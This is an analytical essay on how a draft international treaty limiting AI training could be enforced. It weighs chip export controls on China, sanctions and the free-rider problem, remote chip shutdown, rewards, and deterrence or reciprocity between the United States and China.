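The controls took a long time to have much effect. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use memory that the company had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025. A sanctioned state also keeps the chips it already has, which last a few years. A ban on chip-making tools takes even longer to have an effect, but the effect also lasts longer.

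Analysts disagree about whether the chip export controls on China were worth it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that they mainly sped up China's drive to make its own chips (*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*). Domestic AI chips now have more than half of the Chinese market (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* replies that China has sought self-sufficiency since 2014, and that the controls pushed its companies into using worse products. It estimates that China's most advanced manufacturing process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with about a third of the yield of usable chips. Both sides could be right, since China can make more chips than before and still have less computing power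 than it would have bought without the controls. China also seems to be falling further behind. On generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the company's output will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

For a treaty that limits training, however, China's total matters more than its share. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill 88 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and any one of these sites could pass the draft treaty's training limit in about a day. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because Huawei designed about half of these chips mainly for running finished models and its software is less mature than Nvidia's. But a large training run needs far fewer than 880,000 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed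 limit. It used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American controls, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. Chip controls therefore did not keep China under a limit as strict as this one, though they can keep a country behind its rival.

Export controls on AI chips have not been much use as a bargaining tool. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the H200 case by case. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was roughly as much computing power as Huawei would make all year. Yet Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Chinese companies had not bought a single H200 by mid-May, because Beijing objected. Nvidia sold $2.4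 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Offering to lift a sanction gives little leverage over a government that has decided to do without the goods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

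A state without enough chips can also rent them abroad. The United States moved to close this route to Chinese companies in November 2026, but the rule takes effect only after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). A cloud company can close an account in minutes if it knows who the customer is, but it often may not know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls alone cannot show how a buyer uses a chip or whether the chip has moved to a third country.

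### Trade sanctions and the free-rider problem

General trade and financial sanctions need many more participants. In the best-known study, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 cases at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the aim was modest and closer to 30 per cent when it was ambitious. Stopping an AI project that a government considers vital is an ambitious aim. In 1997, Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five, mainly because force or something else had decided many of the others. But neither count can include governments that kept to the rules because they feared sanctions.

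Even a willing group of countries struggles to enforce sanctions fully because of the free-rider problem, in which all would gain from acting together but each does better by leaving the job to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries each do a tenth of a violator's trade. Joining the sanctions would cost each of them $1 billion, and each values the violator's return to compliance at $10 billion. If every country that joins raises the chance of compliance by 4 percentage points, joining is worth only $0.4 billion to that country, so it stays out. If all ten joined, the chance would rise by 40 points, which is worth $4 billion to each, more than the $1 billion cost.

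A state can profit by staying out of sanctions. Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's imported crude oil before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. After Western buyers pulled out and the price fell, Russia's share rose to more than a third. India had never agreed to join the sanctions, so it broke no promise.

Inviting members to act, as the ILO did over Myanmar and Belarus, does not change this calculation. The draft AI treaty mostly does the same, since its Executive Council can only "call for" sanctions. But it does bar members from selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty. As a result, a country that never joined is cut off from the start, while a member that breaks the rules can keep buying chips until the council acts. The drafters could fix this by extending the chip ban to any member as soon as the treaty's staff certify that it has refused an inspection.

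A duty to impose sanctions changes a country's incentives because abstaining becomes a breach too. In the example, a country would join the sanctions if staying out cost it more than $0.6 billion in lost benefits. But someone has to enforce that duty, and Russia and China ignored the binding UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. Governments may also refuse to join a treaty that could one day order them to stop trading with their largest customer. A duty limited to chips, chip-making tools and cloud access would cost most governments very little, and it would have to be enforced against only a few suppliers.

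The United States can sometimes force others to take part in sanctions by threatening to cut foreign banks off from the dollar. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. But the penalty then becomes American rather than international, and this approach doesn't help when the United States is the violator.

### Remote shutdown and force

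Free-riders would matter much less if the members could switch off a violator's chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would include hardware that shuts down large clusters automatically when they exceed a limit and chips that run only with a valid licence. Nobody has used such a system against a state, so there is no record to judge it by.

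The hard part is deciding who issues the licences. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running. No single rival could then shut down a country's chips, but the United States and China could each go on licensing their own chips during a breach. If every major state had to sign, any of them could threaten to shut down the others' chips by refusing. Shutdown therefore works best against smaller states and on chips that a government says it has lost. Aarne and Petrie would also like unlicensed chips to keep running approved models, which would spare hospitals and businesses, but they expect this to be very difficult to build at first.

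Sabotage and military strikes act fastest, but their record against nuclear programmes is mixed. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme. Syria, however, never rebuilt the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. A strike on a data centre would destroy chips that are expensive and slow to replace, but not copies of the model stored elsewhere, so it would have to come before the training run finished.

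### Rewards and terms for lifting sanctions

A government has more reason to give way if it knows exactly what will end a penalty. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. In August 1998 the Council promised to suspend the sanctions as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the men had arrived in the Netherlands for trial. They arrived on 5 April 1999, and the suspension took effect that day. It needed no further vote, so no permanent member could block it or add new demands. The terms for lifting the sanctions permanently were vaguer, and the Council did not lift them until 2003.

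The draft AI treaty sets no conditions for lifting sanctions. A good condition would be something inspectors can see, such as a site that is open to them and has its chips powered off. The members could then allow chip sales for running approved models, and allow sales for training after a longer period of inspections. A model the state has already trained is harder to deal with. If lifting sanctions requires proof that every copy is gone, the sanctions will never end. Requiring several years of extra monitoring is more realistic.

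Rewards can also help. Under the draft, members may own and make AI chips under supervision without fear of attack, which Scher and colleagues see as a reason to join. Payment has worked in another treaty. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time. Other governments paid it to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. But Russia was short of money rather than defiant. Paying a government that could comply but chooses not to may encourage others to break the rules. A reward must also last. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

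### When the violator is the United States or China

Most of these penalties would fail against the two leading AI powers. Each can veto UN sanctions, retaliate against smaller trading partners and run its own models on its own chips. There are three main views about what, if anything, could restrain them.

One view is that only a mutual threat can stop a state from breaking an AI agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers already face what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI will have its project sabotaged by the others. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side in the Cold War would start a nuclear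 war because both would be destroyed. The best argument for MAIM is that it needs no court, vote or trust, because a government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless has a strong reason to act, whatever a treaty allows.

But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on a guess about what is happening inside a building. Suppose the government is 80 per cent sure that a site is running a dangerous project, thinks such a project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and expects a strike to prevent that half the time. The strike would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points. If it had more than a 4 per cent chance of starting an equally bad nuclear war, it would do more harm than good. Bombing a site in China or the United States could easily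 carry a risk that high. For somebody who put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent, the reduction would be 36 points, so disagreements about force are often disagreements about how dangerous the AI is. The threat could also backfire by making projects hide or rush. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce the danger by building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder version, in which each side could disable much of the other's AI hardware without firing anything.

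A second view is that reciprocal suspension is enough. If one side breaks the agreement, the other stops complying as well, and the prospect of an unrestrained race deters both. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth W and losing it is worth nothing. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the side that cheats first wins the race with probability q, cheating pays only when

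W × (1 − d) × q > 1

The table shows how likely the cheater must be to win before cheating pays.

| Value of winning (W) | If the chance of catastrophe is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

Two equal rivals that started racing together would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps the cheater's chance close to that, which is enough to deter it in the first two rows of the table, but not when a government values victory at three times the status quo. Defeat by a rival is also no better than catastrophe in the model. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather lose to other humans than to an AI, which makes cheating more tempting than it appears in the table.

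The two countries have already used reciprocal pressure in trade. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, while the United States widened its export controls. At the end of October, each agreed to suspend its latest measures for a year. No court or treaty forced them to, but carmakers in other countries had run short of parts by then. The main objection to reciprocity is that lifting an AI limit is dangerous, so it would be wiser to suspend other things first, such as chip sales, shared data or trade concessions, and to keep the limit in place for as long as possible. With that change, reciprocity seems the most workable of the three approaches, at least for a breach that is discovered early.

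The third view is that no treaty can bind a great power on a matter it considers vital. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. After the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A country that limited its AI development because a rival promised to do the same could discover too late that the rival had continued.

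These cases show that nobody can force a great power to comply, but great powers sometimes comply with demanding agreements because they want the other side to do the same. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it for years.
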